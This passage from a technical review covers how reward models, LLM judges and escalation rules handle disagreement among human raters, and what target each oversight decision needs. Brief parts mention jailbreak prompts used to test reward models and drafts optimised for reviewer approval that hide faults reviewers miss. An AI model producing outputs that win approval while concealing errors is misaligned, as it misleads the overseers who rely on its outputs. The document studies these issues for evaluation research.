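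Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry model less confident. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, its average probability for the answer it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But its confidence fell on divided pairs too, so the change doesn't help identify them.

The two new designs do better than guessing, but they would still order 35% to 42% of such comparisons incorrectly. The test also doesn't measure whether their probabilities match the vote shares. A model could rank every pair correctly by divisiveness and still output 0.95 for a pair whose votes split 70/30.

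### Later reward models

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model's probabilities with estimates of how people's preferences would split between two answers. Three people read 150 pairs of answers and guessed how many out of ten people would prefer each one. The model's probabilities differed from the average guess by 16 percentage points on prompts with one correct answer and by 26 on prompts with several good answers.

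They then asked a language model for ten synthetic votes on each training pair and turned these into a margin, which is 0 for a five-five tie, 0.4 for a seven-three split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Training subtracts the margin from the score gap before computing the log loss, so pairs where the synthetic votes agree more need a larger score gap to reach the same loss. The error on prompts with several good answers fell from 26 to 23 points.

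With a margin, the log loss is no longer a proper scoring rule, a drawback that the small test could not reveal. When people split 70/30 on an item, a margin of 0.4 moves the output with the lowest average loss from 0.70 to about 0.74, so a model that fitted its training data perfectly would overstate the size of the majority.

The most elaborate design comes from Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, which has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings. Their reward model has eight small scoring layers on top of one language model, and each layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every answer. Within a layer, uncertainty pulls the probability towards 0.50:

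P(A preferred) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_A² + σ_B²))))

A gap of 2 between the mean scores gives a preference probability of 0.88 when both standard deviations are zero and 0.73 when both are 2. A layer also learns less from pairs on which its uncertainty is high, which encourages the layers to specialise. Some ended up better at predicting preferences about humour and storytelling, and others about rigour and factual accuracy. In a second stage of training, the model learns how much weight to give each layer for a given prompt.

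PRISM reached 79.1% accuracy on HelpSteer2, compared with 76.3% for a standard Bradley–Terry model. On RPR, a dataset where the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion, PRISM reached 83.2% and the Bradley–Terry model 65.9%. But PRISM was trained with labels describing the context, which the Bradley–Terry model didn't have. MiCRo, an earlier mixture model also trained with labels of this kind, scored only about one point below PRISM on each dataset.

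All these figures measure agreement with recorded preferences, so they don't show how well the models predict the way people split. Zhou and colleagues interpret differences between the layers as differences in taste, and the standard deviations as the model's ignorance. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the standard deviation to represent disagreement among raters. With only one recorded preference per pair, the data can't determine which interpretation is correct. Zhou and colleagues do report that the standard deviations were 25% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark, which fits their interpretation.

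PRISM can also create apparent disagreement where there is none, because it compares each layer's score for A with every layer's score for B. Suppose two equally weighted layers are both almost certain that A is better, but the first scores A and B at 11 and 10 while the second scores them at 1 and 0. One of the four comparisons is between the second layer's 1 for A and the first layer's 10 for B. It counts as a win for B, so the combined probability that A is better is only about 0.75. The other 25% comes from the difference in the layers' baselines, but a developer could mistake it for a dissenting minority.

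### A competition in predicting disagreement

Research on reward models has mostly treated disagreement among raters as a side issue. Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions in language processing, focuses on it. The organisers release data with every rater's label, and teams submit predictions for items whose labels they have not seen.

The 2021 competition scored predicted vote shares by cross-entropy, and the 2023 one added the F1 score. F1 rewards a system only for finding the majority label. Cross-entropy measures the split, but its values are hard to interpret. A perfect forecast scores 0.61 on an item that splits 70/30 and zero on a unanimous item, so a system's average depends on how contested the items are. For the third edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced both metrics with distances, which are zero for a perfect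 match. It also divided the competition into Task A, where systems predict the share of raters who chose each label, and Task B, where they predict how each known rater labelled the item.

The four datasets differ a good deal in how many people rated them:

- Sarcasm: 7,036 replies in English, each rated from 1 to 6 by four to six people out of 872.
- Irony: 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with about five yes-or-no labels each from a group of 506.
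- Paraphrase: 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for similarity of meaning.
- Inference: the 500 items of *VariErr NLI*, with labels from four people.

For irony and inference, the Task A score adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. The two rating scales need a measure that takes account of order. If every rater gives a reply 5 for sarcasm, a prediction that everyone will give it 4 is nearly right, while a prediction of 1 is badly wrong. The Wasserstein distance captures this by measuring how far the predicted shares would have to move along the scale, which is one step in the first case and four in the second. Task B uses the error rate for labels and the average miss, as a fraction of the scale, for ratings. Lower is better throughout:

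| Dataset | Task A: random | Task A: most frequent | Task A: best | Task B: random | Task B: most frequent | Task B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 3.350 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 0.676 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.497 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The "most frequent" baseline gives the same answer for every item, either the most common set of shares or the most common label in the training data. On irony, the best system did only slightly better. In Task A, the winner's typical error in the share of raters who saw irony was 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline (both figures are half the Task A scores). In Task B, only one team did significantly better than the baseline.

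Part of the remaining error on irony comes from the scarcity of votes and not from the systems. With five votes per item, a perfect forecast of a 70/30 split would have an expected score of about 0.35. The winner's 0.422 may therefore be closer to the achievable limit than to the baseline. (One of the two systems that tied for first place in this part was trained to minimise absolute distance, the kind of score that can favour the wrong forecast when votes are few.)

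Paraphrase and inference look far more predictable, but they involve the same four people throughout, and the three strongest systems also used the explanations these people wrote for their labels. Few developers have such explanations. All the raters in the test data also appeared in the training data, so Task B doesn't test how well a system predicts a new user's judgments.

Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tasks, started with a language model trained on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement. It put as many of a rater's past labels as possible into the prompt and predicted that rater's label for the new item. Removing the past labels made it much worse, while removing age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. The top three systems all made their Task A forecasts by predicting individual raters' labels and adding up the results. So knowing how particular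 raters label items seems to help predict how the labels will split, at least when those same raters supplied the labels.

### Asking a language model for the split

A developer without a record of each rater's votes could ask a language model how people would split their votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this approach in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026), using models of five sizes on hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, which developers had trained to reason at length on problems with answers a program can check.

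They used three measures. The first is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of raters choosing an option, which directly measures error in the predicted split. The second is the correlation between the predicted and actual spread, p(1 − p), which is higher when the model predicts more disagreement on the items where raters disagreed more. Like Baan and colleagues' entropy error, it doesn't depend on which option is ahead. The third is F1 against the majority label.

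Asking a model for a percentage predicted the split in human judgments better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. The percentage was closer to the actual split in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items. Counting answers was usually better at predicting the majority label, so a developer who chose a method by its F1 score on that label would tend to pick the one that is worse at predicting disagreement.

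On 200 contested items per dataset, the reasoning-trained models had the smaller gap in only 18% of comparisons with ordinary models. Making them reason for longer rarely helped, but asking the ordinary models to write out their reasoning before answering improved their forecasts. In a sample of 40 items where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning-trained model usually treated the labelling instructions as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model took account of differences in people's backgrounds.

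The results don't show that training on checkable problems worsens forecasts of disagreement in general. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning-trained models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons. The contested items were also an unusual test, because Ni and colleagues selected them by their recorded votes, with the minority between a third and a half. If the whole pool of raters splits 80/20 on an item, five raters have about a one in four chance of splitting three to two, either way. A model that correctly forecasts 0.80 for such an item is then penalized for its confidence. Forecasting 0.50 for every contested item would have missed by at most 17 percentage points, which is less than the language models' average miss in every reasoning setting.

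The more worrying result for chatbot preferences is the correlation between predicted and actual spread, which reached at most 0.23 on HelpSteer2 across all the models and prompts. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained directly on the vote shares reached at most 0.02, although the same method reached 0.55 on hate speech. Either HelpSteer2's disagreements depend on things that aren't in the text, or three to five votes are too few to show which pairs are contested.

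Other work does find that language models behave differently on items that divide people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "unknown" more often on questions where three human raters agreed less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in the studies where human coders were more reliable, 13 models matched a held-out person on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an LLM judge matched the raters' winning label 80% of the time when three or four of five raters had chosen it, and 75.5% of the time when only two had.

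The first of these findings concerns only roughly how raters split, the second a single rater's vote, and the third the most common label. A drop in agreement on contested items is partly arithmetic, since nobody can match a random rater more than 70% of the time when raters split 70/30. A judge can do worse on contested items without indicating which items are contested.

### Why judges can seem to beat people

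On the items that divide raters most, LLM judges sometimes appear to agree with human opinion better than humans do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this apparent advantage to how researchers make the comparison. It re-examines three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability.

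Studies usually compare the AI judge with the median of all the human ratings, but compare people with each other in pairs. That favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual quirks. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.40, an ordinary rater's scores will correlate at about 0.55 with the average of five others, even though that rater's judgment hasn't improved.

The effect appears in ratings of how well a description explained the reason for a code change. On the contested descriptions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median human rating, and 0.40 between people. He and colleagues then compared each person with the median of the others. Human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. In a direct comparison with individual raters, GPT-4 kept a small but significant advantage.

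The way contested items are selected adds a second distortion. Researchers call an item contested because its raters disagreed, so human agreement on these items is necessarily low. A judge whose scores played no part in the selection doesn't have this disadvantage. To measure the effect, He and colleagues put one human rater in the judge's place and counted a code summary as contested when the other two raters disagreed. The human judge beat the others by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

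Selecting unanimous items has the opposite effect, because human agreement on them is 1.00 by construction and any judge will look worse. The fairest comparison uses all items together. On that measure, the best judges from the original studies fell short of a held-out person in all nine comparisons, though sometimes by very little. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. These results concern the median rating and the ratings of individuals, and none of the judges had to predict how the ratings would spread.

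Judges that compare chatbot answers have a related fault. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used prompt that lets a judge choose a winner or declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they were divided. In divided pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties. That goes too far when raters split 70/30, since a majority exists, and when some raters missed an error. But a developer who sees only the judge's verdict can't tell that raters were divided.

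### Judges that agree with each other

Researchers often take agreement between several LLM judges as a sign that their scores are reliable. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, checked this against people. Five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between the scores of two raters:

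| What they scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, AI judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Most of that gap disappeared on the third criterion, where answers are easier to check. All three rows use one person's score as the target. The low correlations don't show whether the judges or the people were right. Whether an answer contains invented content is largely a matter of fact, even though Mukherjee and colleagues class it as subjective.

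Averaging more judges helps, but even an unlimited panel would do slightly worse than one more human rater. Mukherjee and colleagues compared averaged panels and single people with the same two human raters, then extrapolated to a panel of unlimited size. Converted from the angles they report, the panel's correlation would be about 0.40 on acceptable language and 0.43 on invented content, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for one person. Shared errors limit the panel, as they limited Kohli's nine judges on ChaosNLI.

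How closely a judge agrees with people also depends heavily on which people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of the three experts and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowdworkers. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, because the crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two pools had consistent but different standards, so a figure for agreement "with humans" means little unless the evaluator names the pool.

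### Training on vote shares

If models are bad at predicting splits, an obvious remedy is to train them on soft labels. Earlier studies found that this also improves accuracy. But collecting more votes per item also corrects wrong labels, and the improvement might come entirely from those corrections. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*.

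The study used pictures of single digits, some from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and others that were artificial blends of two digits, labeled by a model. About six people looked at each picture and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Their majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST pictures and 33% of the blends.

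The researchers then trained the same small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. Moving from the first to the second shows the gain from relabelling, and moving from the second to the third shows the gain from softness. For pictures on which people disagreed, the strongest network gave these results:

| Pictures | Training labels | Accuracy against the new majority | Divergence from the vote shares |
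|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 73.9% | 2.21 |
| MNIST | New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 |
| MNIST | Soft | 76.6% | 0.67 |
| Blends | Original | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Blends | New majority | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Blends | Soft | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Accuracy measures how well a model predicts the majority label, and divergence (lower is better) measures how far its prediction is from the split in human judgments. On MNIST, relabelling did not improve accuracy, so the whole gain of about three points came from soft labels. On the blends, relabelling and soft labels contributed equally to accuracy. On blends where people were unanimous, relabelling added 14.8 points and soft labels added 4.0, because many of the original labels were wrong. For predicting the split, soft labels made the larger difference on MNIST and a substantial one on the blends.

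Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used easy pictures and small networks, and they caution against assuming the same gains for language. Results for chatbot preferences suggest that this caution is justified. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on every vote, which under the log loss amounts to training it on soft labels, and it became no better at identifying divided pairs. Ni and colleagues trained small models directly on HelpSteer2's vote shares, but the models still could not predict which pairs would be contested.

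A pair of chatbot answers contains only part of the reason people disagree about them, whereas a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 contains the reason itself. A model can detect that one answer is seven times as long as the other, and length is the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' table, but it can't determine from the text how many raters wanted a long answer. Their model, which predicts the shares of ratings from 1 to 5, has an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, so the text does contain some information about which pairs will divide people. We don't know how much more a model could learn from the text, because nobody has collected enough votes on ordinary chatbot answers to measure the limit.

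## Which target each oversight decision needs

How much it matters that reward models can't find divided pairs depends on what a developer does with the forecast. Such a model may still pick the more popular answer often enough to rank chatbots, but it is a poor guide to which pairs need more votes. On the tax item, 70 of 100 raters prefer the polished answer A, which a specialist thinks is probably wrong. The right forecast for that item changes with the decision:

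| Decision | What to forecast | Forecast on the tax item |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy another vote | How far the vote would move the estimated split | Hardly at all |
| Whether a known reviewer will approve A | That reviewer's vote | 0.90 for A |
| Whether to block A as false | The verdict of ideal judgment | 0.15 that A is better |
| How to represent the public | The split | 0.70 for A |
| What to reward in training | The verdict, where one exists | 0.15 that A is better |

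### Sending an item to a human

Escalation means passing an item from an automatic evaluator to a person. A common rule escalates the items with forecasts closest to 0.50, but two such items can differ enormously in what a vote would add. On one item, the developer's evidence is as strong as 100 evenly divided votes. On the other, there is no evidence, and every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians write these beliefs as Beta(50,50) and Beta(1,1), where the two numbers work like counts of votes for A and for B. One more vote cuts the expected variance of the split by

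q(1 − q) / (a + b + 1)²

where q is the forecast and a and b are the two counts. For Beta(50,50) this is 0.25/101², or about 0.00002. For Beta(1,1) it is 0.25/3², or about 0.028, more than a thousand times as much. The forecast is 0.50 in both cases, so a rule based on the forecast alone would treat the items the same.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) applies this reasoning to LLM judges. The judge predicts how a pool of raters will split, and a regression on existing labels estimates how many votes that prediction is worth. For example, if the judge predicts 80% for A with a weight of five votes, and three experts then vote one for A and two for B, the new estimate for A is (4 + 1)/(5 + 3), or 0.625. The method escalates the items where one more label should provide the most information about the split.

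Lail tested whether this score measures ignorance rather than disagreement, using 500 three-sided dice with known biases. For each die, the judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, predicted the results of 100 rolls from a short description. The estimate of the judge's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with its actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The judge's stated confidence was not a useful measure of its ignorance, averaging 90.9 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the bias and 14.8 when it was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

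The second experiment used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI. Each item started with between zero and ten human labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items to receive more. Lail then measured how much closer the estimated vote shares came to the real ones:

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
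| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. But starting with the items that had the fewest labels did about as well as ranking by ignorance. The regression had given nearly every prediction the same weight, about five votes, so the items differed mainly in how many labels they already had. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a score like the formula above, was inconclusive (12.7 against 8.2, with a wide margin of error). The experiment is good evidence for tracking how many votes each item has, but it doesn't yet show that a model of the judge's ignorance is worth the effort.

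Entropy is a reasonable guide when the evidence for every item is equally strong, because the formula then favours forecasts near 0.50. In Lail's simulations, entropy lost none of the possible improvement in that case, but about 35 percentage points of it when items had different numbers of labels.

Whether to buy another vote and whether to let an automatic answer stand are separate decisions. If a developer already knows that raters split 50/50, another vote adds almost nothing, but any single label will still disagree with half of them. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) address the second decision in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*. They train a classifier on majority labels and a second model to estimate how the crowd would vote. The classifier answers only when its probabilities are close to the estimated vote shares. Most of their best versions also add the entropy of the classifier's output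 to the score used for this comparison. Without it, a 50/50 output on an evenly divided item would count as a perfect match, and the classifier would answer.

On 312 test items from ChaosNLI, this system could answer 36% of items at 90% accuracy, compared with 8% for a rule based on the classifier's own confidence. The two were about equal on hate speech from the same sources as the training data. The system did better on hate speech from other sources, though Khurana and colleagues report results for the sets of raters that did best on those tests. A developer with a good estimate of the crowd's votes could also use that estimate in place of the classifier's output.

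*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a statistical guarantee that an LLM judge will agree with people at a chosen rate. The method asks the judge the same question up to five times, each time with a different set of example judgments, and uses the average as its confidence. With a target of 85%, it starts from a very strict confidence threshold and checks the judge against 500 human-labelled items. It then lowers the threshold while a cautious estimate of the disagreement rate stays below 15%. Items that miss the threshold go to a stronger and more expensive LLM judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the method gives no answer and doesn't escalate to a person.

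On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the method judged 63% of the items and met its 85% target for agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4, judging every item, agreed with people about 78% of the time. However, these experiments defined agreement in two ways. For a set of summaries with several raters per pair, it meant matching the majority, but for Chatbot Arena it meant matching a single vote, because the data had only one per pair. When people split 70/30 on a pair, even the best judge matches a single vote only 70% of the time, so a high target for single votes leads the method to skip divided pairs even when the majority's choice is clear. When Jung and colleagues collected extra votes, the majority averaged 81.5% on the items the method had skipped and 90.2% on those it had judged.

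A developer can also predict disagreement directly. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, did this for photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. On more than 20% of the photographs, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist. A model trained on disagreement itself predicted it better than a model that forecast the grades and calculated the spread of that forecast, with a ROC AUC of 78.1% compared with 76.6%.

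A model's forecast of the grade can overstate how often doctors disagree, because doctors have information the model lacks. Two photographs might look alike, while the patients' records make every doctor certain that one patient has the disease and the other doesn't. From the photographs alone, the best forecast of the grade is 50/50 for each patient, which implies that two doctors would disagree half the time. A model trained to predict whether two doctors disagree about the same patient can learn that they never do.

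Raghu and colleagues also compared their scores with diagnoses that groups of three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The best model was about as good as a sample of five doctors' grades at ranking cases by how far individual grades strayed from the agreed diagnosis. Disagreement among doctors is therefore a useful warning that any one of them may be wrong, though it isn't proof. In one example, individual doctors gave matching grades to one photograph and widely different grades to another, but the group diagnosis was the same for both.

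None of these methods can detect a mistake that the whole pool shares, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The tax item would also come near the bottom of Lail's list, because after 100 votes another vote cuts the variance of the split by only 0.00002. A second specialist would be far more useful. If that specialist is right 90% of the time and independent of the first, the check would cut the expected variance of the verdict from 0.128 to 0.067. To find items with a shared mistake, a developer has to send specialists a random sample that includes answers every rater seems happy with. If 5% of the accepted answers contain a mistake that all the raters missed, a specialist who recognises it has a 95% chance of finding at least one case by checking 60 of them at random.

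### Predicting a reviewer's approval

If a company wants to know whether a reviewer will approve a draft, the event to predict is that reviewer's vote. Suppose the reviewer must choose between answers A and B to the tax question. Preparing both for publication adds one hour, while preparing only A adds four hours if the reviewer picks B. Preparing only A therefore takes less time on average when the probability of B is below 25%.

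For a reviewer drawn at random from the pool, the chance of B is 30%, so the company should prepare both. For the known reviewer who picks A, the long, polished answer, 90% of the time, preparing only A takes an average of 0.4 hours, compared with one hour for preparing both. The specialist's 0.15 would be a poor guide here because it would lead the company to prepare for B when this reviewer usually picks A.

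A forecast of the average vote isn't enough when several reviewers must all approve. If 70% of reviewers would approve each item in a batch, three random reviewers will all approve about 34% of the items. If 90% would approve half the items and 50% would approve the other half, the forecast for a single vote is still 0.70, but all three reviewers will approve about 43%. To tell these batches apart, the company needs a forecast of how approval rates vary across items. Higher-order calibration tests that forecast.

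An accurate approval forecast is dangerous when a company uses it to choose which drafts to write, because the drafts with the highest predicted approval will include those whose faults reviewers tend to miss. Wen and colleagues tried to measure this risk in a disputed experiment on approval and correctness.

### Blocking a false or harmful answer

A filter for false answers needs the probability that an answer is false, and the right threshold depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If letting a false answer through does nine times as much damage as blocking a true one, the filter should block any answer with more than a 10% chance of being false. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a 30% chance of being false, but only 5% of raters would notice anything wrong. A filter that used the raters' 5% would let them all through, and the 300 or so false answers would do 300 × 9 = 2,700 units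 of damage, whereas blocking everything would do 700 units, one for each true answer blocked.

"Harmful" covers several kinds of judgment. When a written policy forbids instructions for making a weapon, the target is whether the text breaches that policy, even if some raters dislike the policy. Whether a comment is insulting depends more on how the people it targets would take it. To catch something like the coded insult described earlier, a filter needs to predict how judgments split within the targeted group rather than across all raters.

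Mixing a question about harm with a different question also causes problems. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects votes but is missing from the reward model's input. If a developer pools Anthropic's votes on helpfulness with those on harmfulness, the question each vote answered becomes hidden context.

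The researchers tested reward models on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden help. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one:

| Votes used in training | Form of the score | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | One number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | One number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
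| Both | Range, not risk-averse | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Range, ranked by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last two rows, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. Ranking replies by the low end, a score that the reply has a 1% chance of falling below, penalises any reply that some raters would strongly reject. This ranking produced roughly half as many failures as the ordinary pooled model. A model trained only on harmlessness was much safer still, but no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A developer who knows which question each rater answered should therefore keep separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The range is more useful when nobody recorded the question, or when raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

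### Representing a divided public

Sometimes a user wants to know how people's judgments are split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain could not tell from advice based only on the majority's taste whether the other dish appeals to 10% or 40% of its customers.

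An accurate estimate of how users' preferences split doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. If 70% of users prefer funny wedding toasts and 30% prefer sentimental ones, a chatbot that always writes funny toasts will please 70% of them. One that picks the style at random in those proportions will please only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because it often gives people the style they don't prefer. Offering both could please everyone, but users would have more to read.

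Halpern and colleagues also suggest merging the answers from their pairwise calibrated ensembles into one statement. They see random draws from the ensemble as especially valuable for creative work, where variety across many requests matters more than pleasing one person. If users choose for themselves, the target for each answer is that user's vote, and the split in votes only helps the developer decide which choices to offer.

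Random draws on questions of fact would give some users an answer the developer knows is wrong. Xiao and colleagues likewise want a chatbot to match people's preferences only on prompts with no single correct answer.

### Training against the reward

A reward model can match the split perfectly and still produce a chatbot that almost never gives the minority's answer. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. The size of the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

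reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r_A − r_B) equals the odds in the vote. The chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B are therefore

reference odds × (odds in the vote)^(1/β)

On a 70/30 item, the odds in the vote are 7 to 3. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the trained chatbot's odds are also 7 to 3. If β is 0.1, the formula raises 7/3 to the tenth power, and the odds become about 4,800 to 1. The table shows how often the chatbot would give the majority's answer, still with an even reference model:

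| β | Raters split 70/30 | Raters split 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 98% |

With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to make the chatbot give the same answer every time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same rule for two outcomes and applies it to synonyms. Even if people have no strong preference between two words, the chatbot may use one of them nearly all the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more votes doesn't remove the effect, and that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on votes without a separate reward model, leads to policies of the same form.

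The reference model can distort the result in either direction. If it gives B nine times as often as A, then with β at 1 the trained chatbot will give A only 21% of the time, although 70% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where one side's preference practically disappears. In their tests on two small language models, the reference model often gave one of two sampled answers nearly all of the probability. Length may be part of the reason, since an answer that is ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less likely if each extra token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of 0.5.

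That comparison probably exaggerates the loss of opinions, because it concerns exact wordings. A chatbot can recommend coffee in thousands of ways, so one sentence recommending coffee and another recommending tea may have very different probabilities even if the chatbot recommends each drink equally often. The same problem affects the match at β = 1. If A has one wording, B has two equally good ones, and the reference model gives all three the same probability, A appears 7 times in 13, or 54% of the time, instead of 70%.

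Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for improbable answers, which makes the chatbot's odds match the reward model's exactly. Since most possible strings of words are gibberish, the plain version broke one of the models. Its perplexity, usually low for natural text, was about 2,344, compared with 7 under standard training. A second version applies the bonus only to answers the reference model is reasonably likely to give. On Llama-2-7B, with β at 1, it reduced the distance from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero is a perfect match. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the answers became more than twice as long.

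A developer may not want the chatbot's answer rates to match the probabilities anyway. If B has an 85% chance of being the better tax answer, a chatbot that always gives B will be right 85% of the time, while one that gives B 85% of the time will be right only 74.5% of the time. Concentrating on one answer therefore helps when the reward is based on the verdict, but when it is based on the pool's votes, the chatbot will give A almost every time, even though A is probably wrong. A small β means that choosing the wrong target does more harm, and it also magnifies errors in the reward. An error of 0.2 in the score gap moves a forecast only from 0.70 to 0.74, but with β at 0.1 it multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving one answer over the other by more than seven.

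With three or more answers, the reward can even favour one that most raters like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by Borda count. In this voting rule, an answer's count is its average share of the vote against the other answers. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A:

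| Answer | Vote shares against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B earns the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that only 42% do. The three raters who like A best could keep B from winning by falsely ranking C above B, which would cut B's average to 40% and leave A with the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

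The outcome also depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training recovers the true vote shares if some set of scores can produce them. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the dataset contained only comparisons of A with B, the model would correctly predict 60%.

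Votes also don't measure how much people care, and training magnifies the resulting error. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from a mention of the grants and 20% gain twenty, mentioning them would bring an average gain of 3.2 units per user, but the vote is 80/20 against. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to mention the grants or not, the trained model's odds against a mention are about a million to one. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, however many comparisons it has. A developer who cares about the low-income students would have to ask users how much the information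 matters to them, or decide directly whether the chatbot should mention the grants.

### One number or several

Separate numbers are worth reporting because a single 0.70 can't support all these decisions, and the missing information may take less work to collect than it seems. Take a dataset of 10,000 pairs with one vote each. Collecting a second vote on 1,000 of them adds 10% to the number of votes and makes it possible to estimate how far the forecasts typically miss the split. Recording rater codes takes almost no extra work. If specialists take 20 minutes per pair, they can check 300 random pairs in 100 hours. Apart from the specialists' own mistakes, that is enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often the preferred answer is really better. The extra outputs needn't require much computing either, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues showed with a shared model.

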